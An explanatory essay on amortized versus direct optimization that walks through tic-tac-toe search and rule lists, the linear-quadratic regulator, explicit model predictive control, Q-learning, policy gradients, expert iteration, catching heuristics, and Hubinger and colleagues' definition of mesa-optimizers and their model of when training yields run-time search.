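# Heuristics as distilled optimization: when a rule reproduces the results of search, and whether it is then an optimizer

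## Choosing by calculation and choosing by rule

A system can choose an action by comparing its options at the time, or by following a rule that design, learning or evolution shaped beforehand. Researchers in artificial intelligence, statistics and control engineering use both methods, often on the same problem. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show both in full.

One program plays by expanding the game tree. From the current position it generates every legal move, then every reply, until every line of play ends. It scores a win +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and carries the scores back up the tree, assuming each player makes their best move. Suppose the program is playing O and holds the centre, X holds two opposite corners, and it is O's turn. Six squares are empty, so at most 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders of play remain. If O takes a corner, X has to block a diagonal, and the blocking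 move also threatens to complete two lines. O can block only one of them and loses. If O takes any of the four sides, correct play leads to a draw. The two corners therefore score −1 and the four sides score 0, so the program plays a side.

Another program goes down a short list and applies the first instruction that fits: complete a line of three; block the opponent's line; make a fork (a position with two open lines); prevent the opponent's fork; take the centre; take the corner opposite the opponent's; take any corner; take any side. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, used such a list in a 1972 program. For the position above, a programmer can write the instruction about preventing forks as a pattern: if X has two opposite corners and O has the centre, take a side. This program also plays perfectly, in the usual sense that it never loses,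 without building a tree or scoring endings.

Two programs that both play perfectly in that sense can still choose different moves. If X has opened in a corner and O has replied in a neighbouring corner, the list sends X to the centre, after which a careful O can draw. The tree search finds a third corner that forces a win. A programmer could still copy the search exactly by running it once on each unfinished position and storing its answers in a table. If rotations and reflections of a position count as one, tic-tac-toe has 765 positions, 138 of which are finished games, so the table would need 627 entries.

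An *objective* is a function that scores outcomes, such as reward, cost or the chance of winning. In these programs it is the +1, 0 or −1 at the end of a game. *Search* means generating several candidate actions or plans and selecting among them by score. *Run time* is when a finished system chooses, as opposed to when it is trained or designed. A *heuristic* is a rule that picks an action from features of the present situation without comparing the consequences of alternatives. It may be rough or exact, although in ordinary speech the word suggests a rough rule of thumb. A *policy* is a mapping from the situation a system observes to the action it takes. The tree search and the table of 627 answers have the same policy but arrive at it by different computations.

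### Two formulas

*Direct optimization* solves for the best action in the situation at hand, at run time:

a⋆(s) = arg maxₐ J(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is a candidate action (or a whole plan), and J(s, a) is the score that the objective gives to taking a in s. "Arg max" means the action with the highest score, not the score itself, and a⋆(s) denotes that action. In the position with the opposite corners, J is −1 for a corner and 0 for a side, so a⋆(s) is a side.

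The formula also covers problems with no board or opponent. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the example of a robot, where s holds the angles and velocities of its joints and a holds the torques its motors should apply. Amos minimizes a cost, which is the same as maximizing a score once the sign is reversed. Such problems often have no closed-form solution, so numerical methods approach the solution step by step. Whenever the joints move, s changes and the solver has a new problem to solve.

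*Amortized optimization* moves most of that work to an earlier time. A learning process fixes the parameters of a function beforehand:

φ⋆ = arg min_φ E_{s∼p(s)} [ ℓ( f_φ(s), a⋆(s) ) ]

Here f_φ is a function that takes a situation and returns an action, and φ is the set of numbers that determine its behavior, such as the connection weights of a neural network. The distribution p(s) describes how often each situation comes up in training. The loss ℓ measures how far the function's output is from the true solution a⋆(s), and E denotes the average of that loss over situations drawn from p(s). For quantities such as torques, Amos uses the squared distance between the output and the solution. For tic-tac-toe, the loss could be 0 when the function and the search return the same move and 1 when they don't. The average loss is then the share of positions, weighted by how often they come up, in which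 the two disagree, and it is zero for the table of 627 answers.

Once training has fixed φ, the system only computes f_φ(s), which does not include the objective J. The objective was used earlier, to produce the solutions a⋆(s) that the function learned to match. Amos calls a model *fully amortized* if it maps the situation to a solution without access to the objective, and *semi-amortized* if it still uses the objective while it runs, typically over several rounds of improvement. Because the loss is averaged over p(s), it can be low even when errors are large in situations that p(s) makes rare, and it carries no information about situations that p(s) leaves out.

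In machine learning, the minimization over φ is usually done by gradient descent, which changes the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the process that selects a system in this way the *base optimizer* and treats biological evolution as an analogous case.

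The function f_φ is now most often a neural network, and computing f_φ(s) takes one *forward pass*, which is one run of the network from input to output through a fixed number of layers. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, says the practical advantage is that a forward pass replaces solving each new case separately. The word "amortized" comes from spreading out a cost. According to Amos, it entered the field through variational inference, a family of statistical methods that approximate complicated probability distributions by solving an optimization problem for each data point.

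Amortizing can save a great deal of time. In one of Amos's examples, a network that encodes images of handwritten digits handles a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. Those times exclude training, so amortizing is not worthwhile for a problem that comes up only once. If training takes an hour, the network has to handle about 450 batches to make up that time.

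### What a system evaluates at run time

A common case falls between the two types of system the formulas suggest, those that evaluate their options and those that do not. People writing on the subject often assign it to whichever type supports their argument.

A system that uses the objective to search possible futures does the most computation at run time. The tree-searching program generates moves, replies, and replies to those replies, then applies the objective to the endings it reaches. Its score for a move therefore depends on the outcomes that would follow under the rules of the game.

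A system can instead take the action with the highest *cached value*, which is a stored or learned estimate of how well things will go from a state or after an action. A tic-tac-toe program might hold an estimate of the final score for every position. With O to move in the position above, it looks up six numbers, one for each square O could take. If the estimates are good, the numbers for the corners are near −1 and those for the sides near 0, so the program plays a side. It compares all its options using predictions of the objective made earlier, without generating any of X's replies. If the predictions are exact, its choice is as good as a full search's. But if the table mistakenly holds 0.1 for one of the corners, the program takes that corner and loses to a competent opponent, whereas a tree search would find the lost endings.

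A policy that outputs an action with no comparison evaluates no outcomes at all. The table of 627 moves contains a square for each position and no number for how good that square is. The list of instructions tests the board for features, such as two marks in a line with an empty third square, but a test of this kind establishes which instruction applies; it does not estimate how the game will end. Neural networks that serve as policies can mislead on this point, because many of them output a number for every possible action, and the surrounding program takes the largest. Those numbers are usually probabilities of choosing each action. A figure of 0.7 on the centre square means that the policy selects the centre seven times in ten, and it may go with a winning position or a losing one. (Whether a large network carries out some comparison of its own between input and output is a separate matter,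 which its output format cannot settle.)

The intermediate case is hard to place because its formula has the same shape as direct optimization:

a = arg maxₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the usual notation for the cached value of taking action a in state s. The formula is the same as the one for direct optimization, except that Q replaces J. Because the system still takes an arg max, it can be described as optimizing at run time. But the part that takes the most computation, working out what follows from each action, was finished before the situation arose.

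The literature divides in this way. Conjecture counts both learned values and learned policies as amortized. In Amos's robot example, the function to be minimized is a cached value, Q, with its sign reversed, so the problem is to find the best action under Q, and the policy amortizes that problem. Both usages are consistent, because "direct" and "amortized" are relative terms. A choice can be direct with respect to a cached value and amortized with respect to the objective that the value predicts.

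Strong game-playing programs combine these methods. Most chess positions have too many continuations for a program to search to the end of the game, so an engine searches some way ahead and applies a learned estimate to the positions where it stops. Google DeepMind's *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes two leading engines of the time that worked this way. Leela Chess Zero combined tree search with a neural network's predictions of value. Stockfish 16 used a small, fast network that its developers had trained on an earlier version's evaluations. Such engines search at run time, but the scores that guide the search are largely cached.

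### Optimized and optimizing

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what some process has optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. This distinction guards against saying that a heuristic "tries to win" just because it plays perfectly. Their example is a bottle cap, which runs no procedure of any kind but keeps water in the bottle very reliably because a designer went through possible shapes and kept one that worked.

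*Optimized* thus describes something's history, in which a selection process shaped it, and *optimizing* describes what it does now. Neither property implies the other. A student can write the tree-searching program for tic-tac-toe straight from the rules of the game, and it will compare outcomes at every move although nobody has tuned it. Plants are the opposite case, according to Hubinger and colleagues, since evolution selected the heuristics they follow but they don't optimize anything themselves. Humans have both properties, because evolution shaped the human brain and the brain runs searches that evolution never ran, including the ones that led to computers.

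Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that reaching a given level of performance in an environment always requires a minimum amount of optimization, which they measure by how many times a process can halve the set of candidates. Selecting one policy from 1,024, for example, takes ten halvings. The base optimizer can do this optimization during training by selecting a finely tuned rule, or the trained system can do it at run time by selecting finely tuned actions. They note that simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a system trained on that game doesn't need to search.

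A search filled in the table of 627 moves, so a program that plays from the table makes exactly the moves the search would make, but it compares nothing as it plays. The remaining disagreement is over whether that program is an optimizer. On one view it is not, because an optimizer has to search at run time; Hubinger and colleagues define the term by internal search under an explicitly represented objective. A rival view counts any system that reliably brings about high-scoring outcomes, however it picks its actions. Others treat optimizing as a matter of degree, and the mixed systems that Conjecture expects advanced AI to resemble are the natural example.

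This dispute is partly about the meaning of "optimizer", and Hubinger and colleagues concede that the word has no general and precise definition. The rest is factual and concerns how closely a rule can match the search it replaces, what the rule does once the objective or the situation has changed, and whether a network trained into a good policy carries out its own search within the forward pass.

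## How optimization done beforehand is stored in a rule

A table of answers works for tic-tac-toe because the game has only 627 unfinished positions. A chess program or a machine's controller has to handle far more situations than anyone could list, so the results of optimization must be stored in something more compact, such as the weights of a neural network, one or more formulas or, in the most compact case, a single number.

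### The regulator

Control engineers use the name *linear-quadratic regulator* for the best rule for steering a system whose next state is a linear function of its present state and the input, when the costs are squares. Take a quantity x that ought to be zero, such as a boat's distance from its course, and let u be the correction at each step:

x′ = x + u

Here x′ is the value of x one step later. Each step adds a penalty of x² + R·u², where R sets how heavily corrections are penalized relative to errors, and the goal is to minimize the total over all future steps. Solving this directly means choosing an infinite sequence of corrections, so *Infinite horizon linear quadratic regulator* (2009), a set of Stanford lecture notes, describes it as an infinite-dimensional problem.

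The solution starts from a guess about its form. If x doubles, doubling every correction doubles every later error too, and all the costs go up four times. So the lowest possible total from x must be P·x² for some number P. The best correction now is the one that minimizes the cost of this step plus the lowest cost from wherever the step leads:

x² + R·u² + P·(x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2R·u + 2P·(x + u) = 0, so

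u = −P/(R + P) · x

With this u put back in, the expression becomes (1 + R·P/(R + P))·x². By the definition of P it must also equal P·x², and therefore

P = 1 + R·P/(R + P), which simplifies to P² = P + R

This is the *Riccati equation* for the problem. For R = 1 it reads P² = P + 1, and its positive solution is P = (1 + √5)/2 = 1.618. The multiplier is then 1.618/2.618, and the rule is

u = −0.618x

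From x = 10, the first correction is −6.18, which leaves 3.82. The next is −2.36, which leaves 1.46, and two more bring x to 0.56 and then 0.21. The total cost is 1.618 × 10² = 161.8, the lowest possible for any sequence of corrections.

The rule is one multiplication. It contains no cost, forecast or comparison, yet each output is the first entry in an optimal plan of infinite length. If the process has a fixed end, the best multiplier varies slightly with the number of steps left. If R = 1 and the cost of the final error is x², the best multiplier is 0.5 with one correction left, 0.6 with two, 0.615 with three and 0.618 with four. The multiplier converges as the number of remaining steps grows, so one constant rule is enough far from the end. A University of Washington lecture, *Discrete-time Linear Quadratic Optimal Control*, shows the same convergence in a system with two state variables,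 whatever the final cost.

Suppose that corrections become more expensive after an engineer has installed the rule. The controller goes on removing 61.8% of the error at each step. That leaves 38.2% of x and so 14.6% of x², which means that the cost of each step is 14.6% of the cost of the step before. The first step costs (1 + 0.382R)·x², because 0.618² is 0.382, and the whole series adds up to

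(1 + 0.382R)/(1 − 0.146) · x²

At R = 4, the old rule's cost is (2.528/0.854)x² = 2.96x², while the optimum, from the Riccati equation P² = P + 4, is 2.56x². At R = 100, the old rule's cost is (39.2/0.854)x² = 45.9x², while the optimum, from P² = P + 100, is 10.5x².

| R | Best multiplier | Lowest possible cost | Cost of u = −0.618x | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.62x² | 1.62x² | none |
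| 4 | 0.390 | 2.56x² | 2.96x² | 16% |
| 100 | 0.095 | 10.5x² | 45.9x² | 337% |

A fourfold change in R, the weight on corrections, leaves the old rule close to optimal, because total cost changes slowly near its minimum. A hundredfold change makes the rule's total cost more than four times the minimum. A controller that solved the problem afresh at each step, with R as an input, would switch to the new multiplier at once.

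The engineer could have prepared for this. Since P² = P + R, the multiplier P/(R + P) is the same as 1/P, and the solution for every R fits into one formula:

u = −2x/(1 + √(1 + 4R))

This is still a rule, since it compares nothing at run time, but it adapts to any change in R because the engineer left R as a variable when solving the problem. The engineer could just as easily allow for a target other than zero by replacing x with the distance from the target. The formula still gives the wrong correction if the cost changes from x² to some other function, or if the boat starts to respond half as strongly to the rudder. A rule can adapt only to changes in the quantities its makers treated as inputs.

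### One formula for each region

Real machines have limits, so a single linear formula no longer covers every case. If corrections in the example cannot exceed 1 in either direction, the rule u = −0.618x holds only while x is between −1.618 and 1.618. Above that range the best correction is −1, and below it the best correction is +1. The rule now has three linear pieces and a test for which piece applies.

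For systems with many variables and limits, engineers often use *model predictive control*. At each sampling moment, the controller measures the state, uses a model to predict the effect of possible inputs over a fixed number of steps (the *horizon*), and solves for the input sequence that minimizes an objective function while respecting every limit. It applies only the first input, then solves the problem again from the next measurement. This is direct optimization, and it can be slow. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, point out that the method was traditionally used for slow systems such as chemical processes, because the solver has to finish within every sampling interval.

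*The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002, *Automatica*) gave an algorithm that does the solving in advance, working out the controller's entire response as a function of the state. It also showed that this function is continuous and made of linear pieces. Engineers call the method *explicit model predictive control*.

The rule has separate pieces because the best plan reaches different limits in different states. Once the limits reached in a given state are known, the conditions for an optimum become linear equations, and their solution is a linear function of the state plus a constant. That function is correct for every state in which the plan reaches the same limits, and these states form a region with flat sides. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem at one state, find the region around it, move into a neighboring region, and repeat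 until it has covered every state of interest.

At run time, the controller only has to find the region that contains the present state and apply that region's formula, which gives the answer the solver would have reached. *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024), which applies the method to turning satellites, calls this a "table lookup process". In *On the Synthesis of Piecewise Affine Control Laws*, Bemporad, Heemels and Lazar (2010) cite a chip of about 20,000 logic gates that computes such a rule in about a millionth of a second.

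A stored plan can be difficult to use when it has many regions. In the boat example, a controller that stores its whole plan for N steps needs 2N + 1 regions, because the number of steps spent at full correction changes when x passes 1.618, 2.618, 3.618, and so on. Most of these regions begin with the same correction, so an engineer can merge them. The problem is worse in larger systems, where every combination of binding limits may need its own formula. There are 2^m combinations of m limits, which is 1,024 for ten limits and about a trillion for forty. Many combinations never arise, since an input cannot be at its upper and lower limits at once. Even so, *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) states that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem or the length of the horizon, making it impractical even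 to list them.

An exact rule can become large even for a small system. Karg and Lucia tested two systems, a pair of masses on springs and a pendulum balanced on a cart, each with four state variables and one input. The exact rule for the masses, with a horizon of seven steps, has 2,317 regions and takes 691.9 kilobytes to store. The rule for the pendulum, with a horizon of ten steps, has 1,638 regions and takes 444.7 kilobytes.

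At this size an approximation becomes attractive. Karg and Lucia recorded the exact controller's outputs in 25,952 states of the spring system and 88,341 states of the pendulum, and trained neural networks to reproduce them by minimizing the squared difference. This is almost exactly the formula for amortized optimization, with the exact controller's output as a⋆(s). The networks take up 1.93 and 4.77 kilobytes. In 10,000 simulated runs, they brought the systems to rest only 1.5% and 3.8% more slowly, on average, than the exact rules.

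A network this small can replace thousands of regions because it also computes a function made of linear pieces. Each of its units outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. The number of pieces the network can represent grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the memory it needs grows only linearly. A network with a single wide layer and slightly more memory brought the masses to rest 12.5% more slowly. Karg and Lucia also proved that a large enough set of deep networks can represent any explicit rule of this kind exactly, so the approximation error in their tests comes from the networks' size and training.

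An approximate rule can break a limit that the exact rule respects. The network kept within every limit from 97.7% as many starting states as the exact controller did for the masses, and 95.1% as many for the pendulum. To fix this, Karg and Lucia propose a small optimization at run time that looks for the permitted input closest to the network's output. A controller of this kind searches for a best action while it runs, but it minimizes the distance from the network's output instead of the errors and corrections that its designers care about.

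### Learning from reward

An engineer with a model of the system can compute correct answers for a rule to copy, but a program learning by trial and error has only the rewards it receives for its actions. Conjecture identifies collecting solved examples as the central difficulty of amortized optimization and describes two ways reinforcement learning gets around it. *Q-learning* uses its own earlier estimates in place of the missing answers. *Policy gradient* methods estimate which change to the policy would raise reward, without working out the best action.

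Q-learning keeps a cached value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it makes this adjustment:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

α sets the size of the adjustment, γ discounts later rewards, and max_b picks the highest value among the actions b available in the new state. In a simple example, a program walks right along a corridor with two squares, A and B, and an exit to the right of B that pays a reward of 1. All values start at zero, α is 0.5, and γ is 0.9. On the first walk, the value of moving right from B rises to 0.5, while the value of moving right from A stays at zero because B's value was still zero when the program arrived there. On the second walk, A's value rises to 0.225 and B's to 0.75. After many walks, they settle at 0.9 and 1. Each square's value then reflects the reward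 at the exit, so the program can choose a move using only the values stored for its current square.

If the exit stops giving a reward after training has ended, those numbers don't change and the program keeps walking right. If training continues, the numbers adjust slowly. The first unrewarded walk cuts B's value to 0.5 but leaves A's at 0.9, because the update for A used B's old value. A's value starts to fall on the next walk.

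A basic policy gradient method stores no values. It adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π directly:

θ ← θ + α·G·∇ log π(a | s)

G is the total reward that followed the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. Suppose a policy chooses between two buttons and has one adjustable number for each. Both numbers start at zero, so each button has a probability of one half. The program presses the left button and receives a reward of 1. With α = 1, the left number rises to 0.5, the right one falls to −0.5, and the probability of pressing left rises to 0.73. The adjustment would be the same even if the right button would have given a reward of 5. Chance has a large effect when each adjustment depends on a single outcome, which is why Conjecture lists high variance as a drawback of the method. Over thousands of presses, the effects of luck tend to average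 out.

In both formulas, reward is a number that determines the size and direction of an update. It is used in training but is not part of the finished policy. Conjecture describes reward in these methods as only a source of updates, and says that the resulting agents repeat and generalize behaviour that earned reward in the past. This describes the training accurately, but the updates depend only on what a network does and do not determine how it produces that behaviour.

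### Learning from search

A program that can search can use the results as the solved examples that trial and error lacks. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber called one such method *expert iteration* and tried it on the board game Hex. A neural network (the apprentice) learns to predict the moves chosen by a tree search (the expert). The network's predictions then guide the next round of searches, which makes the expert stronger, and the network trains on the improved results.

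AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, works in the same way, and so does Leela Chess Zero. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the procedure for Leela. The network has two outputs: a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. During training the program plays against itself and chooses every move by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that extends a tree of possible continuations one line at a time and returns most often to the moves that look best. In AlphaZero's version, each new line follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

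Q(a) + c·p(a)·√N/(1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average predicted result of the lines that have gone through move a so far, p(a) is the policy's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant. At first the search mostly follows the policy's probabilities. As a move gets more visits, its second term shrinks and Q(a) counts for more. When the search stops, the program plays the move with the most visits.

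In a hypothetical position, the policy gives 0.6 to a capture, 0.3 to a check and 0.1 to a retreat. The capture turns out to lose a piece, so a search of 800 visits ends with 80 to the capture, 680 to the check and 40 to the retreat. The visit shares, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, become the policy's training target. The loss is the *cross-entropy*, which multiplies the logarithm of the policy's probability for each move by the move's share of the visits, adds up the results and reverses the sign. The policy's old probabilities give a loss of 1.19. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.52 when the probabilities equal the visit shares, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the probabilities closer to those shares. The value output trains separately on the results of the games.

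The next time a similar position comes up, the policy favours the check before any search begins. The search no longer has to use visits to discover that the capture fails, so it can use them to look further ahead. The improved search produces better targets, and the cycle repeats. After many rounds, the policy's probabilities reflect searches that were guided by the results of earlier searches, and the policy can encode far more than 800 visits could discover without that guidance. In explicit model predictive control, by contrast, the solver does not improve over time.

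The process can also preserve mistakes. If the policy gives a strong move almost no probability, the search hardly visits it, and training on the visit counts then keeps its probability low. AlphaZero's designers added random noise to the policy's probabilities for the first move of each search, so that the search would sometimes try moves the policy had rated as unlikely. The network may also fail to learn a correct target. Sandmann and colleagues found chess puzzles in which almost all the visits would go to the winning move, while Leela's policy gave another move a higher probability.

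After training, Leela normally plays with search, but its policy can also play strong chess without it, choosing each move in one forward pass.

### Rules that fit their surroundings

Some good rules do not come from a solver. One is the *gaze heuristic*, a method psychologists have described for running to catch a high ball. Once the ball is on its way down, the fielder looks at it, starts running, and adjusts their speed so that the angle of their gaze stays the same. The fielder could in principle estimate the ball's speed, direction and spin, allow for the wind, calculate where it will land and go there, but the heuristic is much simpler.

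Geometry explains why this works. If the ball is at height h above eye level and at horizontal distance d from the fielder, the tangent of the gaze angle is h/d. As long as the angle stays constant, d shrinks in proportion to h. At 45 degrees, for example, a ball 20 metres up is 20 metres away horizontally, and a ball 5 metres up is 5 metres away. When h reaches zero, so does d, and the ball and the fielder are in the same place. This holds regardless of air resistance, spin or wind, provided the fielder can run fast enough to hold the angle.

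While the ball is still rising, the rule needs a different form, because holding the angle constant would mean running away from the ball. If air resistance is negligible, someone standing at the landing point sees the tangent of the angle grow at a steady rate. If the growth slows, the ball will land in front and the fielder should run forward; if it speeds up, the ball will pass overhead and the fielder should go back. This version depends on the shape of the ball's path, so air resistance makes it inexact.

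Neither version of the rule gives the landing point, so a fielder can't use it to work out before running whether the ball is within reach, as the full calculation would allow.

Another kind of heuristic uses several clues to choose between two options. To guess which of two cities has more inhabitants, a person might ask whether each has an airport, a university and a major football club. *Tallying* counts the clues in favour of each city and picks the one with more. *Take-the-best* goes through the clues from most to least reliable and chooses a city using the first one that distinguishes them. Both ignore information that a statistical method such as linear regression would use, but they sometimes predict better than regression, especially with few examples to learn from. Some psychologists have concluded that ignoring information can be an advantage in itself.

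Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love disputed this in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018). Bayesian inference combines data with a *prior*, a set of assumptions held before the data come in. Suppose the prior is that each clue points in a known direction but its weight is probably close to zero, with a typical size η. When η is large, the data determine the weights and the method behaves much like ordinary regression. As η shrinks towards zero, the data have less influence, and all the weights approach the same tiny positive number. The choice between two cities depends only on which has the higher weighted sum, so tiny equal weights give the same choice as large ones, and both amount to counting clues. Bayesian inference therefore becomes tallying when the prior is infinitely strong. Parpart, Jones and Love derived take-the-best in a similar way, from a prior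 that suppresses the correlations among clues.

A continuous range of methods lies between regression and the heuristics, and in all their simulations some intermediate method outperformed both. They concluded that heuristics succeed because they rest on strong assumptions that happen to suit the environment, and that giving information less weight is better than throwing it away. They deliberately left computational effort out of their analysis, so it doesn't weaken the practical case for counting clues when time is short.

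Whether "distilled" is the right word for these rules depends on how they were produced. In machine learning, *distillation* means training a system to reproduce the outputs of another that needs more computation. Karg and Lucia's networks fit that definition exactly. Expert iteration fits it too, with the addition that the system being imitated improves during training. The regulator and the table of regions also reproduce a solver's outputs, but engineers derive them by algebra, so "compiled" would be closer. Learning from reward has no such system to imitate, so "distilled" applies to it only as a metaphor for condensed experience. The word fits the gaze heuristic least well. Practice may have tuned a fielder's running, and evolution may have tuned the ability to track moving objects by eye, but neither process compared the fielder with a solver of trajectories. Parpart, Jones and Love's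 result is a mathematical equivalence, and a person can tally clues without any Bayesian calculation ever having taken place.

### What the rule leaves out

All these routes keep the recommended action but lose most of the information behind it, including how the alternatives compare. In the regulator problem with R = 1, a single correction that misses the best one by δ raises the total cost by (R + P)·δ², or 2.618δ². The optimization produces that figure, but the rule u = −0.618x does not contain it, so a controller with only the rule has no measure of how much a deviation matters. A chess policy keeps a probability for every move, but the retreat's 0.05 in the example records only how rarely the search tried it. Q-learning is a partial exception because its cached values cover every action, though they do not record the events that would lead to those values.

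Storing the results of optimization in a rule also discards the reasons for them. In the chess example, the search shifted away from the capture because of one particular sequence of replies. The training target of 0.10 doesn't record those replies, and if a small change elsewhere on the board makes them impossible, the network has to recognize the difference from whatever features it has learned. In explicit model predictive control, the reason for each formula is the set of limits that bind in its region. An engineer can find that set in the offline calculation, but the controller stores only boundaries and multipliers.

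An engineer can sometimes work out the objective from the rule, given enough knowledge of the surroundings. If the engineer knows that the system obeys x′ = x + u and that the cost has the form x² + R·u², a multiplier of k implies R = (1 − k)/k², so k = 0.618 gives R = 1. If the system responds half as strongly, so that x′ = x + u/2, the same multiplier is optimal for R = 1.81. Multiplying the whole cost by seven leaves every correction unchanged. An engineer who found 0.618 by turning a dial until the boat held its course would have installed the same controller without writing down a cost.

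## The view that an optimizer must search at run time

On the strictest view of optimizing, a tree search for tic-tac-toe is an optimizer, but the table of 627 answers that reproduces its moves is not. In this view's standard definition, from Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. Whether a system meets the definition depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour.

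Looser definitions can wrongly count a bottle cap as an optimizer. Suppose an optimizer is anything that makes some quantity much higher than it would be if the thing were absent. The cap qualifies because it keeps water in the bottle that would otherwise evaporate or spill. Someone who likes the looser definition can also require that the thing be simpler to describe by its goal than by how it works. This excludes the cap, which is easy to describe as a threaded disc.

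The liver meets that extra condition, because it is a complicated organ and it greatly raises a person's bank balance by keeping them alive to earn. It still seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes a bank balance. It breaks down toxins and makes proteins, and it affects income only through the person's health. Anyone who uses a definition based on effects has to pick one of these effects as the objective. The internal definition avoids that problem, because nothing in the liver compares options by their effect on a bank balance.

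Looking inside a program is also useful in practice, because someone may unintentionally train a program that contains an optimizer and would want to know this before running it. A definition based on behaviour can help only after the program has run.

### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Evan Hubinger defended the definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Its host, Daniel Filan, objected that a behavioural definition ought to be easier to use, because gradient descent selects networks mostly by their behaviour and researchers knew very little about what went on inside them. Hubinger replied that a network that searches and a network full of heuristics can give the same results throughout training and then behave differently in new situations. The kind of network produced depends on the *inductive biases* of training, which are its tendencies to prefer some solutions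 over others that fit the data equally well. Those biases favour internal properties such as simplicity, so a researcher has to know what an optimizer looks like inside to predict whether they favour optimizers.

A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned system that meets the internal definition, and its *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses to select its outputs. Its *behavioural objective* is the one an observer would infer from its actions. Hubinger and colleagues define this more formally as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that the behaviour maximizes. Even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioural objective, since its behaviour maximizes a function that equals 1 when the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise.

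OpenAI Five, a group of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, is a less trivial case. Hubinger told AXRP that its behavioural objective was clearly to win. No one could check the network's internal algorithm, but he guessed that it was a "grab bag of heuristics" with little search and no coherent objective inside. Gradient descent had selected those heuristics because they won games.

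An observer also can't always tell from behaviour what objective a system has when it does search. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. An observer would have to look inside the systems, or change the wiring between the button and the lamp, to tell them apart.

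Hubinger and colleagues also explain why plants, unlike humans, have only simple heuristics. Evolution had to spread its selection over a very wide range of conditions, which kept plants' responses simple. An animal with a nervous system, however, can work out some of its behaviour from the circumstances it meets.

Filan questioned how well humans fit the definition. He said he jumps at loud noises, asks questions in an interview because it is in his calendar, and cooks when he is hungry, all without comparing every possible course of action. Hubinger answered that comparing everything before each movement would take too much computation, and that people may act on heuristics most of the time while using search to revise them. He called humans a real but "relatively non-central" example. On this reading, an optimizer may spend most of its time following rules, and the definition sets no minimum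 amount of search.

### When training would produce a search

If good performance needs a certain amount of optimization, either the training process or the trained system has to do it. Developers often use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour heuristics. They expected varied environments to favour search, because a heuristic has to work in whatever situation comes up, while a search only has to find a good action for the present one. They doubted, for example, that tuned heuristics alone could play chess, shogi or Go well.

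They put the argument into a small model. An environment consists of N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Building a system that can apply x bits of its own at run time costs f(x) of them. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning rules, and because no rule helps in more than one situation, each situation gets only 1/N of that tuning. The search is different, because the system can apply all x bits to whichever situation it is in. The best division of effort is therefore

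x⋆ = arg maxₓ [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], with f(x) no greater than P

Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N. Training should keep improving the search until another bit of search takes N bits of training, because tuning also takes N bits to add one bit in every situation.

For example, if P = 100 and f(x) = x², then 2x = N, so x = N/2 until the search uses up the whole budget at x = 10.

| Situations (N) | Run-time search (x) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with no search |
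|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With two situations, search adds 1% to the total. With twenty or more, all the training effort goes into building the search, and adding more situations no longer lowers performance.

Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The most important is that every situation needs a separate policy. If instead half of all tuning is useful everywhere and only the other half has to be divided among the situations, the tuning per situation becomes (100 − x²)·(½ + 1/(2N)). At N = 20 the best x falls from 10 to 0.95, and it stays below 1 however large N becomes. If only a tenth of the tuning is useful everywhere, x can approach 5. The original model therefore favours search because its situations have nothing in common, and a large number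 of situations is not enough by itself.

Many real tasks have a lot in common. In the boat example, a single formula gives the best correction for every distance and every weight on corrections, so it covers infinitely many situations. Counting each one separately in N would be odd, but the model doesn't specify how to count them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague. They compare an environment whose broad features stay the same while its details vary at random with one that has two very different groups of similar situations, and say it is unclear which has the larger N.

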